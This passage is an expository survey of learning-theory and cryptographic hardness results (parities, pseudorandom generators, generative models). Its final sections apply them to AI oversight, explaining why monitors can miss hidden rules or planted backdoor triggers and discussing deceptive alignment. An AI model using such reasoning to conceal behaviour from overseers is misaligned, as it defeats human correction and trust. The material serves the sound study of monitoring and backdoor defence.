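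The network recovers an individual example from gradient entries that estimate shares of the batch. In a batch of four, the share of examples that start with a 1 must be a multiple of ¼, so an estimate of 0.27 with an error below ⅛ means that exactly one example starts with a 1. Other entries of the same gradient estimate the share that starts with a 1 and also has a 1 in the second position, the third, and so on. Each of these shares is ¼ if the example has a 1 in that position and 0 if it has a 0. If several examples start the same way, the network adds another bit to the prefix and repeats the process on a new batch. Once it has enough examples, it can run any learning algorithm on them, including Gaussian elimination.

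This works if bρ < 1/8, where b is the batch size and the computer rounds gradients between −1 and 1 to multiples of ρ. If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the network's size and the number of steps, gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries can. At that batch size, the sampling error is smaller than the rounding error, so the gradient averaged over all inputs would be an equally valid answer. The table shows the limits for 13-bit precision, where ρ = 1/8,192.

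| Batch size | What a suitably built network can learn |
|---|---|
| Below 1,024 | Anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples |
| 1,024 to at least 67 million | At least what statistical queries can learn; the exact limit is unknown |
| Far above 67 million | Only what statistical queries can learn |

Gradient descent can simulate any efficient learner even if it uses the entire training set of m examples at every step instead of randomly chosen batches, provided that ρ < 1/(8m).

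Abbe and colleagues do not think that ordinary deep learning works this way. In their construction, the starting weights contain a complete learning algorithm, and training only supplies it with data. A network built this way to learn parities starts with Gaussian elimination in its weights, whereas ordinary starting weights are random. The theorem also does not provide one network that can learn every efficiently computable rule. Training is an efficient algorithm, so such a network would break every pseudorandom function.

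### Sparse parities and the long plateau

Finding a parity of only k of the n bits takes on the order of n^k statistical queries. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks come close to this limit.

They trained networks on parities of k bits out of n, with k equal to 2, 3 or 4 and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. They tried fifteen network configurations, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers and the smallest possible networks were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), although the exponent was larger for larger n.

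In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not a random search that eventually succeeded by chance, although it looks like one. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, yet in a million runs none succeeded much sooner than usual. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network received.

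The gradient of a single ReLU unit can reveal which bits belong to a parity. If all the unit's weights equal 1 and the loss rewards correlation with the label, the gradient for weight i is, up to its sign, half the correlation between the majority rule and the product of the target and xᵢ. If bit i belongs to the parity, this product is a parity of k − 1 bits, because xᵢ² = 1. Otherwise, it is a parity of k + 1 bits. Majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. For n = 99 and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0004 for the four relevant weights and 0.00001 for the other 95. One gradient over about 100 million examples would be enough to identify the four bits. With smaller batches, training amplifies the difference over many steps.

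Accuracy stays flat because the network needs all k bits at once. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate group of inputs containing one relevant bit. If every relevant weight equals v, each grows at the rate v^(k−1), so growth is slow at first and then speeds up. With k = 3, groups of 10,000 inputs and all weights starting at 1, the error is still 49% after about 97% of the training time, when v has reached about 34. In their ordinary networks, the weights also made progress during the plateau, moving steadily away from their starting values.

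Beyond a certain size, making the networks wider did not speed up learning much, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of units searching. When the networks reused a small training set, they sometimes memorised it first and predicted new examples correctly only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

The proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about n^k examples, but the experiments also succeeded with other starting weights and with one example per batch. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) studies a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. It reports that the number of examples this method needs matches a lower bound of about n^(k−1) for learners that rely on correlations. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*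 (2026) measures how varied a network's internal features are as it learns. It builds on Barak and colleagues' analysis, in which the required network width does not depend on n.

All of these methods are slow compared with Gaussian elimination, which solves the noiseless problem for n = 100 in a fraction of a second, whatever the value of k.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Gradient descent does much better if the training data include intermediate results. Suppose the target is the parity of bits 2, 5, 7 and 9 out of 100. With only the final label, the learner must find one set of four bits among 3.9 million. If each example also gives the parity of bits 2 and 5, and then the parity of bits 2, 5 and 7, the learner first has to find one pair among 4,950. Each later step combines the previous result with one new bit, chosen from fewer than 100 candidates.

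Wies, Levine and Shashua proved a result of this kind for recurrent networks, and Kim and Suzuki proved one for a small transformer that writes out its intermediate results (chain of thought). Both results assume that the training data contain the correct partial parities. Only someone who knows the secret set of bits can produce these partial parities, and they make the set easy to find. The results therefore do not help an attacker who sees only inputs and final labels.

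Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had observed the same effect with images. Each input was a group of k pictures of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped downwards. A network trained only on the parity label succeeded for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely for k = 3, even after 20,000 steps. When the training data also gave the direction of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. For a simplified version of the task, they proved that the parity label's signal about individual pictures shrinks exponentially with k.

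*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers training data whose intermediate steps come from several sources that solve the problem in different ways. It uses noisy parities to show that a learner may be able to predict the answer from such data even if it is hard to tell which source wrote which steps. In its experiments, transformers behaved similarly on noiseless parities.

Even very simple step-by-step processes can be hard to learn when the learner doesn't see the intermediate steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) describes a process that generates bits one at a time, using the same logistic rule at each step to set the probability of the next bit from a weighted sum of earlier ones. For some weights, the last bit is a noisy parity of the input. An efficient algorithm for learning to predict the last bit from the input alone could therefore be used to solve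 LPN.

### Transformers and ordinary random number generators

Most software that needs random-looking numbers for simulations or games uses fast generators that do not claim cryptographic security. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last:

xₜ₊₁ = (a · xₜ + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 7, the sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. The numbers alternate between odd and even, although they look irregular. The output of a secure generator would not have this pattern.

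*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that transformers of modest size can compute such sequences, as well as those of the Mersenne Twister, another widely used generator. The proof does not show that training would find the right weights. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trains transformers on linear congruential generators and finds that the difficulty depends largely on the period, the number of steps before the sequence repeats.

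Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, used a harder family, permuted congruential generators, which shift, rotate and cut off bits of the hidden number before outputting it. The Python library NumPy uses one. The transformers had up to 50 million parameters and learned to continue sequences that were not in the training data, for m up to 2^22, or about 4 million. They succeeded even when the generator output only one bit at a time. Tao and Barkeshli say that some of these tasks are beyond published conventional attacks.

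The number of outputs a transformer needed before it could predict the next ones almost perfectly grew like √m. For m = 2^22, √m is about 2,000. If this trend continued to m = 2^128, a transformer would need on the order of 2^64 outputs, or about 2 × 10^19. These experiments also don't provide evidence against one-way functions, because nobody has shown that predicting such generators is as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

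### Models that write and run code

The variance bound limits what a network can learn about a parity by adjusting its weights, but it does not limit a language model that can write and run programs, which could run Gaussian elimination without changing its weights. The model would only have to try a parity as its hypothesis, and it could have learned about parities and elimination from textbooks.

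A program can also check a guess that the labels are a parity of some of the input bits. Given 150 labelled examples of 100 bits each, it can solve for the parity using about 100 of them and test the answer on the rest. If the labels were random, the solution would fit 50 further examples with probability 2^(−50). So when gradient descent fails on some data, that is weak evidence that a system that can run code would also fail to find the rule.

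Running code does not help with rules that are hard for every efficient algorithm, such as pseudorandom functions, because the program is itself an efficient algorithm. Whether it helps with parities depends largely on the noise. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a program that repeatedly solves 100 randomly chosen equations will succeed after a few attempts, but at 25% even the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm soon becomes too slow as the number of bits grows.

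## Learning to sample from a distribution and learning to evaluate it

The learners in the previous sections mostly predict labels. A language or image model instead has to learn a whole distribution from samples, such as the distribution of English sentences or photographs. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two things such a learner might produce: a generator, which turns random bits into new samples, and an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given outcome. For the total of two dice, a generator could be a program that simulates two rolls and adds them, and an evaluator could be a table that lists 1/6 for a total of 7, 1/36 for 12, and so on.

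In their framework, the learner knows a class of distributions over n-bit strings and receives independent samples from one of them. It must output, in polynomial time and with probability at least 1 − δ, a small generator or evaluator whose distribution is within KL divergence ε of the true one. A learner that always outputs the uniform distribution has a divergence of at most n bits, so any useful learner has to do better.

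### Pairs that no learner can imitate

If one-way functions exist, some samplable distributions are hard to learn either to sample from or to evaluate. One example uses a pseudorandom function f with a secret key and 128-bit inputs and outputs. Each sample is a pair (x, f(x)) for a random x. Anyone with the key can easily generate such pairs and compute their probabilities.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 pairs and outputs a generator within statistical distance 0.1 of the true distribution. Call a pair fresh if its input is not among those 10,000. A pair drawn from the true distribution is almost always fresh and correct, because its input repeats an earlier one with probability of only about 10,000/2^128. The learned generator must therefore output a fresh, correct pair at least about 90% of the time.

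A tester who can query an unknown function can use this to find out whether the function is pseudorandom or truly random.

1. Give the learner 10,000 random inputs with the function's values.
2. Run the learned generator once to get a pair (x, y).
3. If x is fresh, query the function at x and check whether the value is y.

A pseudorandom function passes this check about 90% of the time. A truly random function passes with probability of at most 2^(−128).

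Kearns and colleagues proved that even a divergence of order log n cannot be achieved. Their bound implies that a generator with a divergence of 7 bits at n = 128 would still output a fresh, correct pair at least once in about 80,000 attempts, which is frequent enough for the tester.

A learned evaluator would break the function too. In the exam that Goldreich and colleagues devised, an observer receives a new input x and must tell the function's value f(x) from a random string. An accurate evaluator would pass because it usually assigns a higher probability to x paired with f(x) than to x paired with the random string.

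### Noisy parities

For weaker classes, Kearns and colleagues could show only that evaluators are hard to learn. In their example, each sample consists of random bits followed by a noisy parity of a secret subset of them. A small finite automaton can generate these strings. It has two parallel tracks, one for each value of the parity so far, and switches tracks whenever it outputs a 1 in a position that belongs to the secret subset. After the random bits, it outputs the parity of its current track with probability 1 − η and the opposite bit otherwise. The automaton needs about 200 states for 100 random bits. One can also use it to compute the probability of any string.

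A learner that could find an accurate evaluator could solve LPN. To label an input x, it would compare the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1, and choose the likelier. At η = ¼, the string with the correct label is three times as likely as the other. If an evaluator ranks the two equally or in the wrong order, its divergence on that input's label is at least 0.19 bits. An evaluator with an average divergence of at most 0.019 bits can therefore make this error on at most 10% of inputs.

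The argument does not work for generators, because a generator produces its own inputs and may be unable to label an input it is given. Adding samples together produces new samples with noisier labels, so this doesn't give an accurate generator. Kearns and colleagues left open whether an efficient learner could find one.

### Easy to generate, hard to evaluate

Kearns and colleagues also found distributions for which an efficient learner can find a perfect generator, even though small evaluators probably don't exist. In these distributions, each output bit is the OR of at most k hidden random bits, and a hidden bit can feed several outputs.

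To see why evaluation is hard, suppose three of the outputs are "x₁ or x₂", "x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₄". The probability that all three equal 1 is the fraction of assignments to the hidden bits that satisfy all three conditions. Counting the assignments that satisfy a long list of such conditions is #P-complete, where #P is a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP. With k = 3, a single circuit for each length can encode every such list, because each condition can have an extra hidden bit that switches it on or off.

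The learner avoids this counting problem by reconstructing the circuit. An OR of three random bits is 0 one time in eight, so the learner can tell from the frequency of zeros how many hidden bits feed an output. If two such outputs are both 0 one time in 32, they depend on five hidden bits in total, so they share one. The learner works out the rest of the circuit from similar frequencies, in polynomial time for any fixed k.

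The "Hidden Coin" distributions have small evaluators, but efficient learners cannot find them. Let N be the product of two secret primes. The source flips a biased coin and outputs N with a second number, which is a random square modulo N for heads and a fixed non-square times a random square for tails. The result assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell these non-squares from squares without the factors of N.

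For N = 33, the squares 1, 4, 16, 25 and 31 can represent heads, and 2, 8, 17, 29 and 32 tails. If heads comes up 70% of the time, each heads number has probability 0.14 and each tails number 0.06, so an evaluator would reveal which numbers are squares. But a generator can take a random number from the training sample and multiply it by a random square, such as 25, modulo 33. This turns 4 into 1 (both heads) and 8 into 2 (both tails), so the generator reproduces the coin's bias without access to the coin flips.

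This generator has to store its training sample, and it needs roughly 10,000 numbers to get the bias right to within about 0.01. Kearns and colleagues conjectured that no efficient learner can find a much shorter generator. In PAC learning, by contrast, if a class of small circuits is efficiently learnable, some efficient learner outputs hypotheses whose size grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so it doesn't have to memorise its data.

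### Easy to evaluate, hard to generate

Generating is the easier task in these examples, but Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* shows that evaluating can also be easier. It gives a class of distributions for which an efficient learner can find an evaluator but not a generator. It also shows that for some distributions, the size of either kind of hypothesis must grow in proportion to 1/ε.

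Some distributions built from digital signatures are easier to learn to evaluate than to learn to sample from. Suppose each sample consists of the same public key, a random n-bit message and its signature, and each message has exactly one valid signature. After one sample, the learner has the public key and can check signatures, so it can assign probability 2^(−n) to any message with a valid signature and 0 to anything else. But an accurate generator would produce valid signatures on new messages, which a secure signature scheme prevents.

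The signature scheme has to be chosen with care. In plain RSA, the signature on a message m is m^d mod N, where d is the secret exponent. But anyone can produce valid random message-signature pairs without d, by picking a signature σ first and using the public key to compute the message it signs, σ^e mod N. Practical schemes prevent this by hashing the message before signing it.

In the signature example, anyone who holds the signing key has a small generator. The uniform distribution over one of Blanc and colleagues' large evasive sets has no small generator, although it has a small evaluator if membership in the set is easy to check.

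| Samples | Learning a generator | Learning an evaluator | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and values of a pseudorandom function | Hard | Hard | One-way functions exist |
| Random bits and a noisy parity | Left open in 1994 | Hard | LPN is hard |
| ORs of a few hidden bits | Easy | Hard, as no small evaluator exists | Small circuits cannot solve #P problems |
| Hidden coin | Easy | Hard | Squares modulo N are hard to recognise |
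| Signed random messages | Hard | Easy | Secure signatures exist, with one per message |

### Generating examples without being able to label them

The trick of choosing the signature first works for any one-way permutation, a one-way function g that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Let b(s) be a bit that is easy to compute from s but that no efficient algorithm can predict from g(s) noticeably better than by guessing. Goldreich and Levin showed in 1989 that the parity of a random subset of the bits of s has this property, even if the subset is public. Anyone can sample pairs (g(s), b(s)) by picking s first, but no efficient algorithm can compute b(s) from g(s).

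*A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (Chen, 2026) builds a class of rules on this idea. Each rule has a secret set r of positions, and its input is a string t and a switch bit. If the switch is 0, the label is the parity of t on the positions in r. If the switch is 1, the label is the parity of g⁻¹(t) on those positions.

A learner can find r by solving linear equations from the examples with switch 0. To generate an example with switch 1, it picks a random s and outputs g(s), labeled with the parity of the bits of s at the positions in r. Suppose r contains positions 1 and 3, and g(110) = 011. If s = 110, the learner outputs the input 011 with label 1. Because g is a permutation, g(s) is uniformly random, so the generated examples have exactly the right distribution. A predictor that receives 011 would have to recover 110. It can label all inputs with switch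 0 but can only guess on inputs with switch 1, so its accuracy is at most negligibly above 75%.

Chen proved this relative to an oracle that computes g for everyone. In that setting, the result is a counterexample to a 2021 conjecture that if a class of rules is hard to learn, it is also hard to learn to generate its labelled examples. The oracle seems unnecessary, because if g has a public, efficient program, the learner and the generator can run it themselves. A more important limitation is that Chen's rules are not efficiently computable. Labelling an input with switch 1 requires inverting g, so a learner that has found r has identified the rule but can't apply it.

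Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, had already given an example without this limitation, which Chen does not cite. Xiao's rules also have a switch. With one setting, the label is a bit of a number N, and with the other, it indicates whether the input x is a square modulo N. After enough examples, the learner knows N. It can then generate labelled squares as r² and non-squares as −r², since N is a product of two primes for which −r² is never a square. For N = 33 and r = 5, this gives the square 25 and the non-square 8. (Other non-squares are easy to recognise, so the generator can label them directly.)

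Anyone who knows the factors of N can recognise squares modulo N, so Xiao's rules have small circuits. Finding such a circuit from examples is hard if recognising squares is hard without the factors. A large quantum computer could factor N, so Xiao's result does not extend to quantum learners. Chen's result does, provided that g resists quantum attacks.

Both separations concern specially chosen classes. For the class of all small circuits, learning to generate is at least as hard as learning to predict labels on samplable inputs, as in the hierarchy of five capabilities. Xiao's proof requires accurate generators, and he notes that there is no known counterpart of boosting for turning slightly accurate generators into accurate ones.

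Chen's main result is that, relative to another oracle, a learner that receives its samples as quantum superpositions can efficiently learn to generate some distributions that a quantum computer with ordinary samples cannot. The superpositions let the learner find a secret shift that would take exponentially many ordinary samples to find.

### Next-symbol probabilities and compression

An autoregressive model, such as a typical language model, computes the probability of each possible next symbol given the symbols so far. We can use it as a generator by drawing one symbol at a time from these probabilities, and as an evaluator by multiplying the probabilities of a text's symbols.

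Arithmetic coding uses the same probabilities to compress messages. Suppose a model assigns probability ¼ to *b* as the first letter, ½ to *a* after *b*, and ½ to *b* after *ba*. To encode the message *bab*, the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities, with *a* at the bottom and *b* at the top.

| Letter | Probability | Interval |
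|---|---|---|
| b | ¼ | 0.75 to 1 |
| a | ½ | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| b | ½ | 0.8125 to 0.875 |

The last interval contains exactly the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.1101, so the sender transmits 1101. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and each time picks the part that contains 0.1101.

The interval's width is the product of the probabilities, here 1/16, which corresponds to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In general, a message with probability p under the model takes at most log₂(1/p) + 2 bits. Each symbol adds the logarithm of 1 over its probability, and training a language model usually means minimising the average of this quantity. A model with an average loss of 0.8 bits per character would compress a text of a million characters to about 100 kilobytes.

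If the data come from D and the model is Q, the code is on average KL(D ‖ Q) bits longer than the best possible code, apart from rounding. Kearns and colleagues' measure of error is therefore the average number of wasted bits. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the correspondence also works in reverse, because a code word of ℓ bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−ℓ). The receiver's program is also a generator, since it turns random bits into samples from the model.

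Someone with the key to a pseudorandom function f can compress each 256-bit pair (x, f(x)) to the 128 bits of x. An efficient learner without the key can't regularly shorten a pair by even ten bits, because the compressed lengths would then distinguish the pairs from random strings.

### Limits of autoregressive models

Some distributions are easy to generate and evaluate but have no efficient autoregressive model. For example, let each sequence be g(s) followed by s, where g is again a one-way permutation and s is a random 128-bit string. These sequences are easy to generate. They are also easy to evaluate, because a sequence has probability 2^(−128) if applying g to its second half gives its first half, and probability 0 otherwise.

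Given g(s), an accurate autoregressive model would have to assign each bit of s a probability close to 1. If an efficient model gave the correct s even a 1% probability on average, we could invert g 1% of the time by sampling the model's continuation of g(s). More training data would not help, since no efficient program computes the right probabilities. But if s comes first, the task is easy, because the model only has to produce 128 random bits and then compute g(s).

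Lin and colleagues proved a similar limit in 2021, based on worst-case hardness. Their sequences consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that satisfy it. If small circuits cannot solve all NP problems, no autoregressive model of polynomial size can represent the distribution of these sequences correctly, no matter how long it is trained.

A model that can first write a hidden draft avoids the problem when it generates. It writes s in the draft, then outputs g(s) and s. But to compute the probability of a visible text, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the drafts that could have led to it, which can be hard.

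### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to the data, and a network learns the score of the noisy data, which is the gradient of their log density. The score points in the direction of the fastest increase in density. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction of the score while the noise level falls.

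Estimating the score can be computationally hard even with plenty of data. Min Jae Song, one of the researchers who studied the cosine neuron, proved this in 2024 for the Gaussian pancakes of Bruna and colleagues. For an ordinary Gaussian cloud, the score at a point x is −x. For the layered cloud, the score also has a component that points along the secret direction towards the nearest layer. If each layer is 0.006 standard deviations thick, the average squared difference between the two scores is about 28,000. Anyone who could estimate the score accurately at low noise could therefore tell the clouds apart by comparing the estimate with −x. Telling them apart is infeasible if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

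Even a model that has learned its distribution perfectly may be hard to use for conditional sampling, which means fixing part of the output and sampling the rest. Filling in a damaged area of a photograph is an example. Suppose the data are pairs (s, f(s)), where f is a one-way function. Fixing the second part and sampling the first amounts to inverting f. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues used this idea to prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are distributions that a diffusion model can sample quickly but that no efficient algorithm can sample given a partial measurement. Generating complete samples until one matches the measurement can take exponential time. They also showed that no method is much faster in the worst case if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

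### Data from very small networks

Many generative models feed Gaussian noise through a neural network. If the network has no hidden layer and ReLU outputs, efficient algorithms can learn the resulting distribution from samples. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do this in general for networks with one hidden layer. This holds even when each output uses only on the order of log d/log log d hidden units, where d is the number of noise inputs. Earlier hardness results needed two hidden layers and polynomially many units.

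The network's output looks Gaussian in every direction except a secret one. In that direction it is far from Gaussian, but its low moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) almost match those of a Gaussian. If the first nine moments match in 1,000 dimensions, a learner that relies on moments must use averages of products of ten coordinates, of which there are about 3 × 10^23. The main difficulty in the proof was achieving this match with network weights of only polynomial size. Like other statistical query bounds, the result needs no unproved assumption but covers only statistical query algorithms.

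A learner that mistook this output for an ordinary Gaussian would make a large statistical error, but no efficient statistical query algorithm could detect it from samples. For the Gaussian pancakes, no efficient test of any kind could detect it if the lattice assumption holds. The error might therefore never matter to anyone who only looks at samples. With pairs from a pseudorandom function, however, anyone who holds the key can immediately recognise a false pair.

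## What the duality implies for an overseer

An overseer, such as a company monitoring its own AI model, has to judge what a system will do, often before the system acts. The overseer can watch the system respond to some inputs, may have its code, and has limited computing time. Learners in the duality face the same conditions, so its theorems limit what an overseer can achieve.

### Three ways to fail

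Suppose a system answers yes or no to 100-bit requests, and an overseer has recorded its answers to a million random requests. The table shows three systems that would defeat the overseer, each for a different reason.

| When the system says yes | Why the overseer fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Always, except for one secret request | The record almost certainly omits the exception | Evidence about the exception |
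| When a pseudorandom function with a 1,000-bit key outputs 1 | Finding the key takes too long | The key |
| When an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1 | Ordinary network training does not find the subset | Solving linear equations |

The probability that the record contains the secret request is about 10^−24. If it doesn't, the record is equally consistent with the actual system and with one that always says yes, and an overseer can't use it to tell them apart, even with unlimited computing. The Occam bound doesn't help, because it guarantees accuracy only on all but an ε share of inputs, and a single request is a far smaller share than any realistic ε.

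With the pseudorandom function, the record contains more than enough evidence to predict most answers, but no efficient algorithm can use that evidence if the function is secure.

For the parity, the limit comes from bounds on statistical-query and gradient methods. The bounds apply only to those methods, so an overseer who fails with them should try a different kind.

An overseer may not know which of these problems they have. A trained monitor would be right about half the time on both the pseudorandom function and the parity, so the overseer could not tell from its accuracy alone that one of them is easy.

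### What looks random to a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much of a dataset an observer with limited computing time can explain. The observer looks for a program that assigns probabilities to the data and runs within a time limit T. The best program minimises

(length of the program) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities).

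Finzi and colleagues call the first term of this minimum "epiplexity", which measures the structure the observer can extract. The second term, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer.

A pseudorandom generator can turn a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time faces only 128 bits of uncertainty about the output. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a polynomial-time observer, the time-bounded entropy of n output bits is at least n − 2 − nε, where ε is the best advantage an efficient test can achieve. If ε is one in a billion, the output looks like at least 999,997 random bits, with almost no structure to learn. So when an overseer's best model leaves some behaviour unexplained, the overseer cannot generally tell whether the system is acting at random or following a hidden rule.

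The order in which an observer sees data also matters, as it does for autoregressive models. Finzi and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time observer needs more bits to describe a one-way permutation's output and then its input than to describe the input first, and the difference grows faster than log n. An overseer who sees a system's outputs and tries to infer the hidden state behind them may be working in the direction that needs more bits.

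Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell updates based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned one update rule, rule 15, and made slow but steady progress on rule 54. They made no progress on rule 30, and Finzi and colleagues conclude that predicting its output is intractable with limited computation.

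However, a program with rule 30 built in needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates to get the right answer. The models therefore failed because of their method, as a trained monitor does on parities. An experiment with rule 54 supports this reading. When both had little computing power, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did worse than one that predicted the final row directly. With enough computing power, the model that wrote out the rows suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to simulate the rule.

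In another experiment, the models were given a starting row of 32 cells with h of them hidden, and predicted the row four steps later. They eventually reached the best possible accuracy, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h, as if they were trying all 2^h possibilities. This exponential growth is probably avoidable too. After four steps, each cell depends on only nine starting cells, so a program could work along the row, tracking at most a few thousand combinations however many cells were hidden.

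These experiments show how hard it can be to tell whether a problem is hard or the method is slow. Finzi and colleagues cannot feasibly search through all programs, so they estimate their quantities by training neural networks. A high estimate of randomness may therefore only mean that the networks missed a pattern.

### If one-way functions exist

If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can predict every efficient system from its behaviour. Accepting rougher predictions doesn't avoid this limit. Impagliazzo and Levin observed that universal extrapolation that is of any use at all takes as long, up to a polynomial, as nearly optimal universal extrapolation.

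Claims of a general oversight method therefore deserve suspicion. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a proof that some algorithm efficiently learns all small circuits would refute standard cryptographic assumptions. So would a proof that some efficient monitor predicts every efficient system from observations alone. The theorems do not rule out a monitor that works well on a particular system or a restricted class of systems.

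Having the code helps a great deal when the overseer also has the input, because they can run the system and see what it does. But the overseer may want to know whether any of the 2^100 possible requests would lead to a harmful answer, and unless P equals NP, no efficient method can answer that question for every system. The overseer may also be unable to tell from the code what the right answer would be. If auxiliary-input one-way functions exist, then by the theorem on white-box learning, even a learner that has the program that generates its labelled examples cannot always label new inputs well.

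### Recognising planted behaviour

Sometimes an overseer can see what a system does on an input but needs to know whether someone has tampered with it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker picks a rule from a known class and a distribution of inputs.
2. The game draws a random input from that distribution as the trigger.
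3. The attacker picks a second rule from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but agree with the original on all but an ε share of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original rule with a random input or the altered rule with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has the rule's full code and can run it, but the output doesn't show whether the original rule would have given the same answer.

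A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient defender is almost always right whenever ε is small enough. Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender can relearn the rule from random examples, which will rarely include an input where the two rules differ, and then compare the relearned rule's answer with the answer being checked.

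Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues proved this for programs that can all consult the same random function, and they conjecture that it also holds without such a function if one-way functions exist. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even one that can read the full code.

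With decision trees, a defender can detect a trigger without learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has at most about a 0.05% chance of needing more than 20 checks. Suppose the original and altered trees disagree on fewer than one input in 2^40. Then the trigger must need more than 20 checks in at least one of the trees. Otherwise, at least one input in 2^40 would follow the same two paths as the trigger, and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs. A random trigger rarely needs more than 20 checks in the original tree, so it almost always does in the altered one, and the defender can detect it by counting the checks.

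Unlimited computing time would not make every class defendable. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues showed that the best possible defender's error rate is proportional to dε, up to a maximum of one half. If d = 1,000, reliable defence therefore requires ε far below 0.1%. Suppose every input is one of 1,000 equally likely points on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Changing one answer affects 0.1% of inputs and produces a rule that looks as ordinary as the original. The code does not show which rule came first, so even a defender with unlimited time lacks the evidence to tell.

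Christiano and colleagues study planted behaviour as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because their attacker must be able to hide a change at a randomly chosen input, whereas in deceptive alignment the exceptions arise from the training data and the model's architecture, and nothing makes them random. They also consider relearning an unsatisfying defence against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a system reaches its answer, as the check on decision trees does, but they know of few examples.

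### If one-way functions do not exist

If one-way functions do not exist, an overseer can predict an efficient system without its code, but may need an enormous number of observations. About s/(ε²δ) observations are enough for a system with s hidden bits, by Hirahara and Nanashima's bound for impersonation.

Take s = 10^12, roughly the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. With tolerances ε and δ of 10%, the bound is

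10^12 × 100 × 10 = 10^15 observations,

ignoring constants. At a million observations per second, collecting them would take about 32 years. Nobody has shown that this many are necessary. Naor and Rothblum's lower bound of about s/ε, which holds for some systems, gives 10^13, or about four months at the same rate.

These tolerances are loose for safety purposes. With ε at 10%, the predicted probability of any event can be off by 10 percentage points, so the overseer could predict that the system never does something it does 5% of the time. With δ at 10%, the error can be larger than that one time in ten. Reducing both to 0.1% raises the bound to 10^21 observations.

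The count of 10^12 hidden bits assumes the overseer knows none of the weights. An overseer who has the weights only needs to learn what they leave out, such as a secret key or the contents of a private memory. If the missing information is a 1,000-bit key, the bound falls by a factor of a billion. Someone who knows the training program and the data but not the weights lacks only the random choices made during training, which may all come from a short seed. These reductions are inferences from the bound, which depends on how much the observer does not know.

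Computation would be a bigger obstacle than data. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner usually runs in time polynomial in the time it took to create the system. Finzi and colleagues put the training compute of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B at about 10^25 operations. Even if the overseer's running time were only the square of that, it would need about 10^50 operations.

Real overseers have a fixed amount of compute, so the distinction between polynomial and longer running times may not be the most important one for them. Finzi and colleagues suggest that smaller gaps, such as the gap between quadratic time and higher polynomials, are probably relevant to machine learning too. Cryptographers have designed schemes around a gap of this size, and these might remain secure even if ordinary one-way functions did not exist. A monitor with little compute could then fail to predict a compute-intensive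 system that a monitor with more compute would predict.

### Do the hard cases resemble trained models?

The theorems don't establish that secure cryptography makes it impossible to oversee a capable AI system, because none of them covers models produced by ordinary training. Apart from a few points that Christiano and colleagues make, the arguments for and against that conclusion are inferences from the theorems, not published results.

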